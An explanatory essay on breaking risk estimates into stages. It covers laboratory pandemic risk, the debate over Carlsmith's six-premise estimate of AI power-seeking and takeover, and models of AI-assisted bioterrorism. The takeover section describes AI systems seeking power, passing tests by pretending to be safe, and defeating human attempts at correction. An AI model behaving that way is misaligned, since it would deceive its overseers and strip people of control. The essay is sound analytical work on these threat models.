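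The double counting and the missing route are mistakes in the calculation, whatever the data showed. The other disputed inputs were mostly facts about laboratories that somebody could have collected: how many laboratory-years level 3 covers, how often exposures go unnoticed, whether laboratories with sealed cabinets have fewer infections, and which workers had vaccines. Fouchier had a reasonable case on one of these, because the 0.2% came from ordinary laboratories and other microbes and may well be too high for a facility like his. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that extra precautions deserve some credit and left the amount to impartial assessors. For such a laboratory, the evidence supports a figure lower than theirs by an unknown amount, but not a figure millions of times lower.

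### When an opponent chooses the branch

Unlike pumps, people who intend harm can choose among their options. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with a long event tree in which some branches stood for attackers' decisions. Experts supplied the probabilities of those decisions in advance, as if they were equipment failures. A committee of the US National Research Council criticised this in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It argued that an attacker's choice depends on how likely each option is to work and on what the defenders have done, so a model should calculate these probabilities instead of taking them as inputs.

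Suppose an opponent has two options, one with a 10% chance of success and one with 40%. A tree that gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen puts the overall chance of success at 25%, but an opponent who knows which option is better succeeds 40% of the time. The size of the error depends on how well informed the opponent is, since one who can't tell the options apart does no better than 25%.

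### The chance that the argument is wrong

Lipsitch and Inglesby ended their reply with a more general objection to very small numbers. It comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they argue, the result is a conditional probability. It is the chance of the disaster given that the argument behind the calculation is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the formula used earlier for the firm and its contract gives

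P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reasoning looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶, to the reader's estimate, while the report's figure contributes about 10⁻⁹. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

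An error rate of one in a thousand is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a modelled estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Studies of hospitals imply dosing errors in 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on the calculations. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Lipsitch and Inglesby's 2014 article seems to contain such an error. It gives the lowest death toll of an accidental pandemic as 2 million, but its own lowest inputs (24% of 7 billion people infected, 1% of them dying) multiply to about 17 million, which also fits its later totals.

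Ord and colleagues estimate how likely an argument is to be sound by multiplying three probabilities: that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate if the theory is, and that the calculations are correct. If each is 99%, the argument has a 97% chance of being sound. This is also a stage-by-stage estimate, but its inputs are near 100% and it doesn't need to be precise.

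The correction to Fouchier's figure can be large. Consider a reader who is 99% sure that his whole chain is right and who would accept the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, 0.01% a year, if it is wrong. That reader should expect an accidental pandemic from such a laboratory about once in a million years, 33,000 times as often as Fouchier did.

Extra uncertainty could lower a probability as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. This argument is weaker for larger estimates. Eight stages at 50% each, for example, give 0.4%. Someone who is 90% confident in that figure and otherwise believes 5% ends up at 0.86%, about double. Most of that comes from the 5%, which is a direct estimate and has all the weaknesses of one. Correcting for possible error is therefore decisive against figures like one in 33 billion,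 but much less so against a sceptic whose answer is a fraction of a percent.

A second, different argument for the same conclusion can shrink the allowance for error. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a hidden flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments can share causes of failure, just as pumps can. If a tenth of the flaws come from an assumption that both arguments make, the chance that both are flawed is about one in 10,000, only ten times lower than for a single argument.

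## What did the argument over AI takeover estimates show?

No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can check estimates of its risk against outcomes, as they can for reactors and Shuttles. The dispute is still useful because several people put numbers on the same list of stages and argued publicly about the differences. The list comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, who was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Carlsmith asked how likely it is that by 2070 people will permanently lose power to AI systems that they built and can no longer control.

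### Carlsmith's six premises

His argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He made each premise conditional on the ones before it:

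| Premise, given the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
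| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

The two lowest figures lower the overall estimate the most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the circumstances it meets, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but only if it had a particular pattern of goals and nobody caught it. On premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the defeat of humanity, and that people might respond effectively after such a shock.

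Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the list. He attached little weight to the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the six original figures in place.

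He also knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and cited Yudkowsky and Kaufman on it. The three biases he warned of are essentially Yudkowsky's three faults. He thought the first two, revising too little and avoiding high probabilities, could still affect his numbers. He accepted that the third, leaving out other routes, applied to his list, so his figure was a lower bound. For instance, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or a system that falls short of his definition might seek power anyway.

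However, Carlsmith didn't think that a shorter argument was necessarily more reliable. Takeover still requires advanced AI to arrive, go wrong and defeat attempts at correction, and someone who gives it a single probability can easily forget to allow for one of these. He added that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and that some outcomes really do have many requirements.

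As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe, which again makes about 5%. If he had been choosing middling probabilities out of habit, halving the number of premises should have raised the answer a lot. But the check is weak, because he already had 5% in mind and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Every scenario that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, so the short version can't be less likely than the long one, but the exact products are 4.6% for the short version and 5.1% for the long one. The difference is trivial, but it suggests that he fitted the three estimates to the earlier answer.

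### Which side gets the conjunctions?

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also worked, thought 5% was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021), he gave the premises of the three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of his hope came from the chance that advanced AI would take longer to arrive than he expected.

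Part of Soares's complaint was about the method. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Soares noticed that 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and worried that Carlsmith's probabilities were mostly a product of the format. This coincidence is weak evidence by itself. Carlsmith's six figures run from 40% to 95%, and his three-premise version comes out well under the 12.5% that the format would supposedly produce.

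Soares's own numbers are a better demonstration. He guessed that the six-premise list would give him a lower answer than the three-premise one, and it did. His six estimates were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%, down from 77%. The total fell because he had replaced each of his two 95% figures with a group of figures that multiply to about 90%. He took this as a sign that even he had not revised the later stages far enough. Another cause may be that he was rounding to the nearest 5%. If a 95% stage is split into two equal parts, each should get about 97.5%, and rounding both down to 95% lowers the result by about five points. So a forecaster who knows about the fallacy and is willing to use extreme numbers can still lose a tenth of the total by splitting stages, though that is a small part of the gap between 77% and 5%.

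Soares's more original argument concerned survival. Carlsmith had tried to remove any bias from gloomy wording by also stating the argument in positive terms, as the chance that at least one of the bad things fails to happen. Soares replied that this keeps the bias, which now appears as an overestimate of survival. Catastrophe still needs all six premises to hold, while survival needs only one to fail, so someone who gives each premise 50% will put the chance of survival at 63 in 64. He argued that a fair test would list the things that all have to go right. In his example, humanity reaches 2070 alive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. These were not Soares's own estimates.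 He wanted to show that the same caution that leads to 5% for catastrophe leads to over 77% if the list is about survival, and he feared that Carlsmith's answer depended mainly on which outcome was broken into conditions that must all hold.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three things. People might survive with less than 20 years' notice, and a mediocre research community might succeed if the problem is fairly easy. A 30% chance of survival when at least one of the three is missing would raise the overall chance from 22.5% to 46%.

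The same test applies to his own list. He didn't think that half or more of the risk from power-seeking AI came from scenarios outside his six premises. If he was right, the correct total was less than twice his product. The mirror argument is therefore most useful as a reminder that each product is a lower bound on the probability of its own outcome. Someone who accepted both sets of numbers would know only that the chance of catastrophe is between 5% and 77.5%. To narrow that range, the forecaster has to decide what happens in the many cases that neither list covers, such as a short warning time followed by a competent response.

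### Some claims really do need many things

Carlsmith also defended the use of stages in general. Suppose someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction requires several separate unlikely events, so a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. He thought every claim is conjunctive to some true degree, and that a good breakdown into stages matches it. But he agreed that if you did win the lottery just before New Year, you should start to suspect that whoever made the prediction has some strange foresight, and worry much more about the shark.

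He advised making any common factor that links the stages a premise. If Trump's chance of the nomination depended on whether he was a really effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the chance that he was, and separately allow for the chance that he would win even if he wasn't. This is the same approach as first estimating whether an actor is capable.

The factor linking the stages is harder to name for AI. Carlsmith suggested very rapid progress, general incompetence in how governments and companies respond, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is "right about stuff in general". He thought the last was the most plausible link, which concerns whose picture of the world is correct, because he saw no physical reason why a difficult technical problem should go together with an early arrival date or a poor public response. He sketched a two-step argument on that basis, using the probability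 of advanced AI by 2070 and the probability that the pessimists at MIRI are right about what follows.

We can use the published numbers to estimate roughly how much this link could matter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that Carlsmith's six figures are right and a 10% chance that Soares's six are. Averaging the two views at each stage and then multiplying gives 7.3%. The correct method is to multiply within each view first and then average the two products, which gives 11.5%. Averaging first is the same mistake as in the example of the actor of unknown skill, but its effect here is much smaller. However the forecaster divides the weight between the two views, the correct answer is never more than about 1.8 times the incorrect one, whereas Soares's total is 13 times Carlsmith's. So ignoring the common factor explains some of the gap between a sceptic and a pessimist on AI takeover,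 but most of it comes from their different estimates for the stages.

aront, who had argued that rival pictures of the world are the main source of the fallacy, looked for the link in the figures that reviewers of Carlsmith's report had given. With six stages there are 15 possible pairs, and for each pair aront calculated whether reviewers who gave a higher probability to one stage also gave a higher probability to the other. In 13 of the 15 pairs they did. If each pair were an independent coin toss, a result that lopsided in favour of positive links would happen about 0.4% of the time.

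aront then told readers to put almost no trust in this. The 15 comparisons share the same six columns of numbers, so they aren't independent, and aront admitted that the calculation might not have appeared in the post if it had come out the other way. There were only about ten reviewers. One of them, Soares, entered the table with figures that aront had made by splitting his three answers evenly, which builds in some agreement between stages. Even if the pattern is real, it shows that some reviewers are more worried than others across the board. It does not show that any single reviewer failed to condition. But it does matter to anybody who wants to combine the reviewers' views, because someone who averages them stage by stage will understate the result.

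### What happens when forecasters are shuffled

A health economist who writes as Froolow combined views in this way and concluded that people were overestimating the risk. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of a blog and two online forums where AI risk is often discussed, asking for probabilities based on Carlsmith's premises without the 2070 deadline. Froolow then used a computer to make 5,000 artificial forecasts, picking one respondent's answer at random for each stage, so an optimist's first figure could be combined with a pessimist's second. The method came from a paper on why humanity has seen no sign of aliens. In the typical artificial forecast, the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was 1.6%, and more than half of the forecasts were below 3%.

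Froolow argued, correctly, that low answers affect the product more than high ones. In a chain of 60% figures, replacing one with 10% cuts the product to a sixth, whereas replacing one with 100% raises it by only two-thirds. Shuffled chains therefore often come out very low. Those low results may not be justified, because shuffling assumes that a person's answer at one stage is unrelated to their answer at the next.

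A reader illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters, one who gives each of six stages a 10% chance and one who gives each 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, so somebody who trusts them equally should expect a risk of about 47%. If a computer instead creates forecasts by randomly mixing their answers, the average risk falls below 3%, because nearly all of these forecasts include at least one 10%. Most of them treat some stages as likely and others as unlikely, which neither forecaster believes.

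Froolow agreed that this was the strongest objection and checked how much it mattered. The products of each respondent's own estimates averaged about 17.3%, and the shuffled forecasts averaged 9.6%. Missing answers make the comparison rough, but shuffling seems to have cut the estimate by nearly half. Froolow thought an error of that size was tolerable when people's estimates differ by factors of ten or more.

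The rest of the fall, from 9.6% to 1.6%, came from the choice of average. Froolow used the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds of all n forecasts together and takes the nth root. This gives tiny values a strong influence. Froolow described the artificial forecasts as possible worlds with different levels of risk, so the ordinary average is the right one. For example, if one fair coin decides whether a second coin lands heads 99% or 1% of the time, the chance of heads is 50%. The geometric mean of the odds can be a sensible way to pool several experts' opinions on one question.

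Another reader found a contradiction in the results. About 7.6% of the artificial forecasts gave a risk above 35%, and those alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall chance of catastrophe, which was supposed to total 1.6%. Froolow replied that the spread of the forecasts mattered more than any single summary of them, since the best policy for a low-risk world differs from the best policy for a high-risk one. That is a reasonable point, but it doesn't justify 1.6% as the overall chance. The exercise does give a rare measurement of how wrongly assuming independence affects a group of real forecasts, and in this case it roughly halved the estimate.

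### Is it enough to say that you conditioned?

The argument restarted in 2025, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The 2.6% that he reached came from five stages:

| Stage | His probability that things go well | Probability that things go badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody ever builds AI agents much more capable than people | 10% | 90% |
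| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| If not, more sophisticated methods do | 70% | 30% |
| If not, a near miss leads people to shut the AI systems down | 60% | 40% |
| If not, the AI systems still can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

He knew of the fallacy but denied committing it, because he explicitly conditioned each stage on the failure of the earlier safeguards. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because a candidate who had passed three stages would very probably pass the rest, whereas doom would be far from certain even in a world with misaligned AI agents (ones whose goals conflict with what people want) and no warning. He pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply at all.

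Harms accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that Bentham's Bulldog was not making the most obvious errors. But he argued that people can think they are conditioning when they aren't. His main evidence was a sentence in which the blogger appealed to "the outside view on each step", meaning a judgement based on how such things generally turn out. Harms argued that once a forecaster has assumed several specific and surprising events, there are no similar cases left to judge by, and the forecaster relies instead on a vague sense of what sounds moderate. Harms's example of a century of 99% years illustrated the same mistake.

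The second and third stages are a good test of the charge. He gives ordinary training a 70% chance of working in the second stage and more sophisticated methods the same chance in the third, although the third stage assumes that ordinary training has already failed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that making AI safe is easy, in which case each approach works 95% of the time, and a 40% chance that it is hard, in which case each works 32.5% of the time. Ordinary training then works 70% of the time, matching his estimate. But if it fails, there is a 90% chance that the problem is hard, and the chance that the more sophisticated methods work drops to 39%. Using 39% in the third row raises the total to 5.3%, about twice his answer.

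This doesn't prove that he made the mistake. He may have started with much higher confidence in the sophisticated methods and lowered it to 70% after imagining the failure. Neither Harms nor any other reader can tell from the number alone. A forecaster could answer the charge by stating the figures from before and after imagining the failure, so that others could debate whether the change was large enough.

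Harms raised a different problem with the first stage. Bentham's Bulldog told him that the 10% chance of never building such AI covered the whole future and included a worldwide ban. Harms objected that the possibility of people stopping is not a good reason to call the risk low, because whether they stop depends partly on how dangerous they think the AI is. Someone who opposes a ban because the 2.6% estimate reassures them weakens one of the reasons the estimate was low.

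Harms had also called Bentham's Bulldog more confident of a good outcome than the average expert. A commenter on *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* disagreed, citing a large 2024 survey of AI experts in which the median answer was 5%, and skilled forecasters who put the risk below 1%. If the commenter had the figures right, the 2.6% estimate was fairly ordinary. But its agreement with direct estimates is only limited support for it, because people who judge a whole outcome at once also make errors, and a surveyed expert may have spent only a few minutes on the question.

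### Two premises make most of the difference

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, kept the same six premises and reached 30%:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
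| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 30% | 69% |

Three people who knew about the objection used the same list of stages and reached very different estimates, so the list didn't force a low answer on anyone. A long list does make the answer sensitive to moderate differences at each stage. No two figures in any row differ by more than a factor of 2.4, yet the products differ by a factor of 13.

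Carlsmith differs most from the others on premises 3 and 5. If he used Soares's figures for only those two, his product would rise from 5% to 27%, and with Lifland's it would rise to 19%. If he kept his own figures for those two and used Soares's for the other four, it would rise only to 13%.

Lifland did object to the form of Carlsmith's argument. He thought its premises led readers to consider whether some particular system would take power and to forget how many developers there would be. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, there is only a 60% chance that all ten do. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which players think about positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, that would be a position in which no developer is going to release a system that takes power. Carlsmith replied that asking how the world reaches a good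 future would bring in too many subjects, including deliberate misuse and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed, though, that his report could have put more emphasis on the need for a state in which nobody releases such systems.

People have also attacked premise 2, which makes much less difference. In a 2025 comment thread, Yudkowsky ridiculed Carlsmith for supposedly giving only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues goals by itself. Another commenter, who agreed that the report suffered from the multiple-stage fallacy, corrected him. The 80% was the chance that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems if they were possible, and APS is a narrower category than agentic AI. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

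A third commenter then offered to bet on the premise as written, suggesting that spending of more than $1 billion a year would count as a strong incentive. The commenter who had corrected Yudkowsky had put the premise at 90%, but on reflection thought it might be closer to 95%. He didn't doubt that people would pay enormous sums for such a system, but he wondered whether some other kind of AI, without an accurate picture of what power over people would bring, might be more competitive by then. They also noticed that Carlsmith had never said what counts as strong. Part of the dispute therefore came from an undefined word, which is a risk with any stage that nobody could settle by observation. The dispute also made little difference to Carlsmith's estimate, since raising the 80% to 100% would only move his product from 5.1% to 6.4%.

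Premises 3 and 5 raise questions about AI that no rule for combining probabilities can answer. On premise 3, Carlsmith gave some weight to the possibility that AI systems will do what people train them to do. Soares thought that building a system that reliably defers to people would require far greater mastery of its inner workings than researchers have. Harms and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog disagreed similarly about current chatbots. Bentham's Bulldog considered them friendly, while Harms thought that no existing AI is aligned and that chatbots only look friendly because they are too weak to do much damage.

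Premise 5 concerns what people would do after a first disaster. Soares described Covid-19 as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, yet it had not led to a worldwide end to the riskiest virus research. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but thought the reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, pointed the other way. He expected research bans and intense international cooperation if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds, but doubted it would ever happen, because an AI able to do that much harm would probably be able to finish the job.

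That last reply is also an argument about conditional probability. If few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but no more, then premise 5 is much more likely given premise 4. Carlsmith was somewhat sympathetic, and told Soares he had been thinking about revising his estimate for premise 5 to reflect a stronger link between the two. Doubling it to 80% would raise the product of his estimates to 10%.

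## How is AI-enabled biological risk broken into stages?

Carlsmith gave six probabilities, which his reviewers could dispute. Several prominent sceptics about AI-enabled biological risk describe a similar series of obstacles only in words, leaving readers to judge how much each one lowers the risk. The models that multiply probabilities come from researchers who set out to measure the risk.

Both kinds of work draw on much the same list of stages, which Sandberg and Nelson (2020) called a risk chain in *Who Should We Fear More*. Broadly, somebody must intend harm, find the necessary knowledge, have the practical skill to apply it, produce the harmful material and use it, and the harm must then spread. An AI system adds to the risk if it raises the chance of passing at least one stage without lowering the others by as much.

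If AI helps with only one stage and leaves the others unchanged, it can raise the total probability by at most a factor of 1/p, where p is that stage's probability without AI. If 80% of would-be attackers could already find the knowledge they need, perfect AI assistance with that stage would raise the total by a quarter. If only 5% could, it might raise the total twentyfold. Much of the sceptical case is that the true figure for knowledge is nearer 80% than 5%, and that the low-probability stages are ones where a chatbot is little use.

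### The sceptical case in words

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the public evidence on the knowledge stage. The most careful studies at the time compared how well people did on planning tasks with a chatbot and the internet or with only the internet. Two of these studies, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from one of its models without giving full details. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is weak evidence about the systems of 2026, and studies this small could easily miss a moderate benefit.

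Their other argument doesn't depend on the state of the technology. Information usually helps with an early stage, but an attacker would still need specialist training, equipment and materials. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had followed the effect of better information through to the later stages, so they recommended analysing the whole chain. They mention estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. Turning that count into a probability of attack would require an estimate of how many of those people would want to carry one out.

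Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the skill to handle living material throughout a project is a greater barrier than obtaining the material. Living organisms change and behave unpredictably, so people acquire that skill through long trial and error. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, develops the point in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. She concentrates on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't fully put into words. Some of it belongs to individuals, some exists only in a team that works together, and some lies in the way an organisation runs. No single person has all of it, and a novice can't tell which of an AI system's instructions are wrong.

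Her main example is a Soviet weapon designed at one institute and produced at a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory received detailed instructions and samples, yet its staff took five years to succeed. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only after a team of the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took three years of testing. In the terms used here, the factory had passed the knowledge stage, but its chance of passing the production stage was still poor for years. However, this was a state programme that eventually succeeded, and the example doesn't show how often a small group would fail or how far a modern AI system could replace the visiting team.

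Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also describes stages that work against each other. The secrecy of a covert programme gets in the way of the learning that production requires. The mere threat of an inspection has led programmes to stop work, move equipment or destroy their own records. An actor who is good at staying hidden may therefore be worse at the practical work, although general competence would help with both. She doesn't say which effect is larger.

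Lentzos and colleagues also argue from history that if biological weapons were easy to make, more states and terrorist groups would have achieved satisfactory results. The record suggests that the probability of the whole chain has been low, but it can't show which stage made it low. Suppose the chance of an attack over some period was 0.1%. That could mean a 10% chance that somebody intends one and a 1% chance that the person is capable, or a 0.2% chance of intent and a 50% chance of capability. An AI system that made everybody capable would raise the risk a hundredfold in the first case but only double it in the second. Intent and capability may also be linked, because people are less likely to attempt something they expect to fail.

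The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different kind of argument. In the blog post *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he disputes Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. That outcome is far worse than an epidemic, and the post isn't specifically about AI. Thorstad objects that Ord reports familiar facts about laboratory accidents, weapons programmes and cheaper biotechnology but never shows how they lead to 1 in 30. Ord asks what happens when so many people are able to start a pandemic that one of them wants to, and Thorstad replies that questions are not arguments. Thorstad's earlier posts list about a dozen reasons for doubt, but these are separate considerations and don't form a chain.

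Thorstad thinks the estimates of 1% to 3.3% common among effective altruists like Ord are too high, but he doesn't offer a figure to replace Ord's. A reader pointed out that relying on present evidence is difficult because home biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023, and data about that can't exist yet.

None of these four arguments relies on multiplying stage probabilities. Yudkowsky's objection is about probabilities that someone has multiplied, so here it can apply only to numbers a reader assigns to the stages, or to the informal impression that so many obstacles must make the risk tiny.

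### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson built a mathematical model of who would probably be responsible if a biological event happened, one of the many actors with few resources or one of the few with a lot. They weren't mainly trying to estimate how likely an attack is. In the model, each actor has some level of power and has to pass N steps. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, from close to 0 for very weak actors to close to 1 for very strong ones. Power follows a power law, so weak actors are extremely common and strong ones extremely rare.

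If an actor with power x has probability s(x) of passing each of N equally hard steps, it passes all of them with probability s(x)ᴺ. The share of successes that comes from actors of that power is proportional to s(x)ᴺ times the number of such actors.

In an invented example, the number of steps determines whether weak or strong actors account for most of the expected successes. Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that a weak actor passes each step with probability 0.2 and a strong one with probability 0.9. With six steps, the expected number of successes is 0.064 for the 1,000 weak actors combined and 0.53 for the strong actor, so the strong actor accounts for 89% of the total. With three steps, the figures are 8 and 0.73, so the weak actors account for 92%. Sandberg and Nelson concluded more generally that the likely perpetrator in a long chain is powerful, even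 though weak actors are far more numerous, but that weak actors quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls.

In their model, the steps are independent only once the actor's power is fixed, as in the earlier example of an actor of unknown skill. The model therefore already includes the most important common factor. It leaves out anything that a single level of power can't capture, such as an actor who is skilled in a laboratory but careless about secrecy.

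When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does the most to limit which actors can succeed. According to Montague (2023), Sandberg and Nelson warned that a single step much harder than the rest might overturn their conclusion about which actors pose the greatest threat. The sceptics and their critics disagree about whether hands-on skill is such a step.

### From a capability test to a yearly risk

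AI companies test whether their models can help with biological tasks, but the scores are not estimates of risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), tries to convert test scores into such estimates. Its model covers individuals and groups of up to five people who deliberately cause an epidemic, defined as one that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model multiplies six factors: the number of people with the money to try, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an epidemic follows, and the number of deaths.

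He then imagines that controlled trials show that AI assistance enables a further 10% of people with a science degree to complete a demanding laboratory task, and helps them write an attack plan that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. The table shows his main inputs before and after this change, assuming no new safeguards. The last row is their product.

| | People with a PhD in laboratory biology | People with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering | Other people |
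| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an epidemic follows | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

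The columns add up to 0.16% a year before the change and 1.1% after it. Righetti ran simulations that allowed for uncertainty in each input, and got 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. The source of the risk also changes, much as it does when Sandberg and Nelson shorten their chain, with the share from biologists with a PhD falling from about three-quarters of the total to about a fifth.

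These figures are based on little evidence. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a PhD biologist would struggle outside a narrow speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online help. Some dismissed the evidence about tacit knowledge because much of it dates from the 1980s and 1990s. The only explicit published estimate he found put novices' chance of success at 0% to 5%, and a rough comparison with error rates in other technical work put it at 0.02%. When he wrote, he knew of no public study that had measured how well non-experts do laboratory work, though a trial with novices has since provided some of that evidence.

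Intent is even harder to estimate. Righetti's reference classes, which included past plots, attempts to assassinate US presidents and surveys of extreme beliefs, gave rates from 0.00002 to 0.1 attempts per million people a year. He expected most people to remain uncertain about this input, because plots that fail or that police quietly stop may never appear in public records.

### Which links between stages the model includes

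Splitting people into three groups accounts for an important dependence, because biologists are more capable than other people and, by Righetti's estimate, at least ten times more likely to try. If he had treated all 220 million people as a single group and multiplied the average for each stage, the same inputs would have put the yearly chance before the change at 0.027%, about a sixth of the figure he gets by keeping the groups apart.

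Persistence is another common factor. He assumed that of those who put in a month of work, 32% carry on for three months and 8% for a year. When he combined this pattern with forecasts of how the chance of success rises with time, people willing to spend at least six months accounted for 85% of the expected successes among science graduates. An AI system that helped only the most persistent would add little, because most people give up long before.

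Righetti also recognized that the chance of overcoming obstacles outside the laboratory should be conditioned on success within it, since that success is evidence of ability or determination, a point several reviewers of an early draft had raised. He noted that the adjustment should be small if success in the laboratory was mostly luck. When AI lets less able people pass the laboratory stage, passing is weaker evidence of ability, which should lower their chances at the next stage. He assumed that AI help with planning would roughly cancel this effect, so he left the 26% unchanged.

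He made the adjustment by judgement, without formally modelling the correlation between the stages, and the report is inconsistent about its size. He writes that he raised the figure for people without a PhD from about 20% to 50%, but his tables use 26%. Using 50% instead raises the present risk only slightly, from 0.16% to 0.20%, but it raises the risk with AI assistance from 1.1% to 2.0%, because most of that risk comes from people without a PhD.

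Changing one input at a time also does not show the effect of changing several together. If only the laboratory success of science graduates rose to 10%, expected deaths in the model would be fewer than 10,000 a year. If only their rate of attempts rose to one per million, expected deaths would be fewer than 33,000. If both happened, expected deaths would be more than 100,000. Righetti thought it plausible that people would try more often if they believed AI had improved their odds, so he doubled the rate of attempts for the two less expert groups. Without that doubling, the risk with AI would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

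He also gave every group the same 20% chance that an epidemic follows, though his reviewers thought the chance should depend on expertise. The model excludes states, larger groups and other kinds of biological attack, so he said its result is better seen as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

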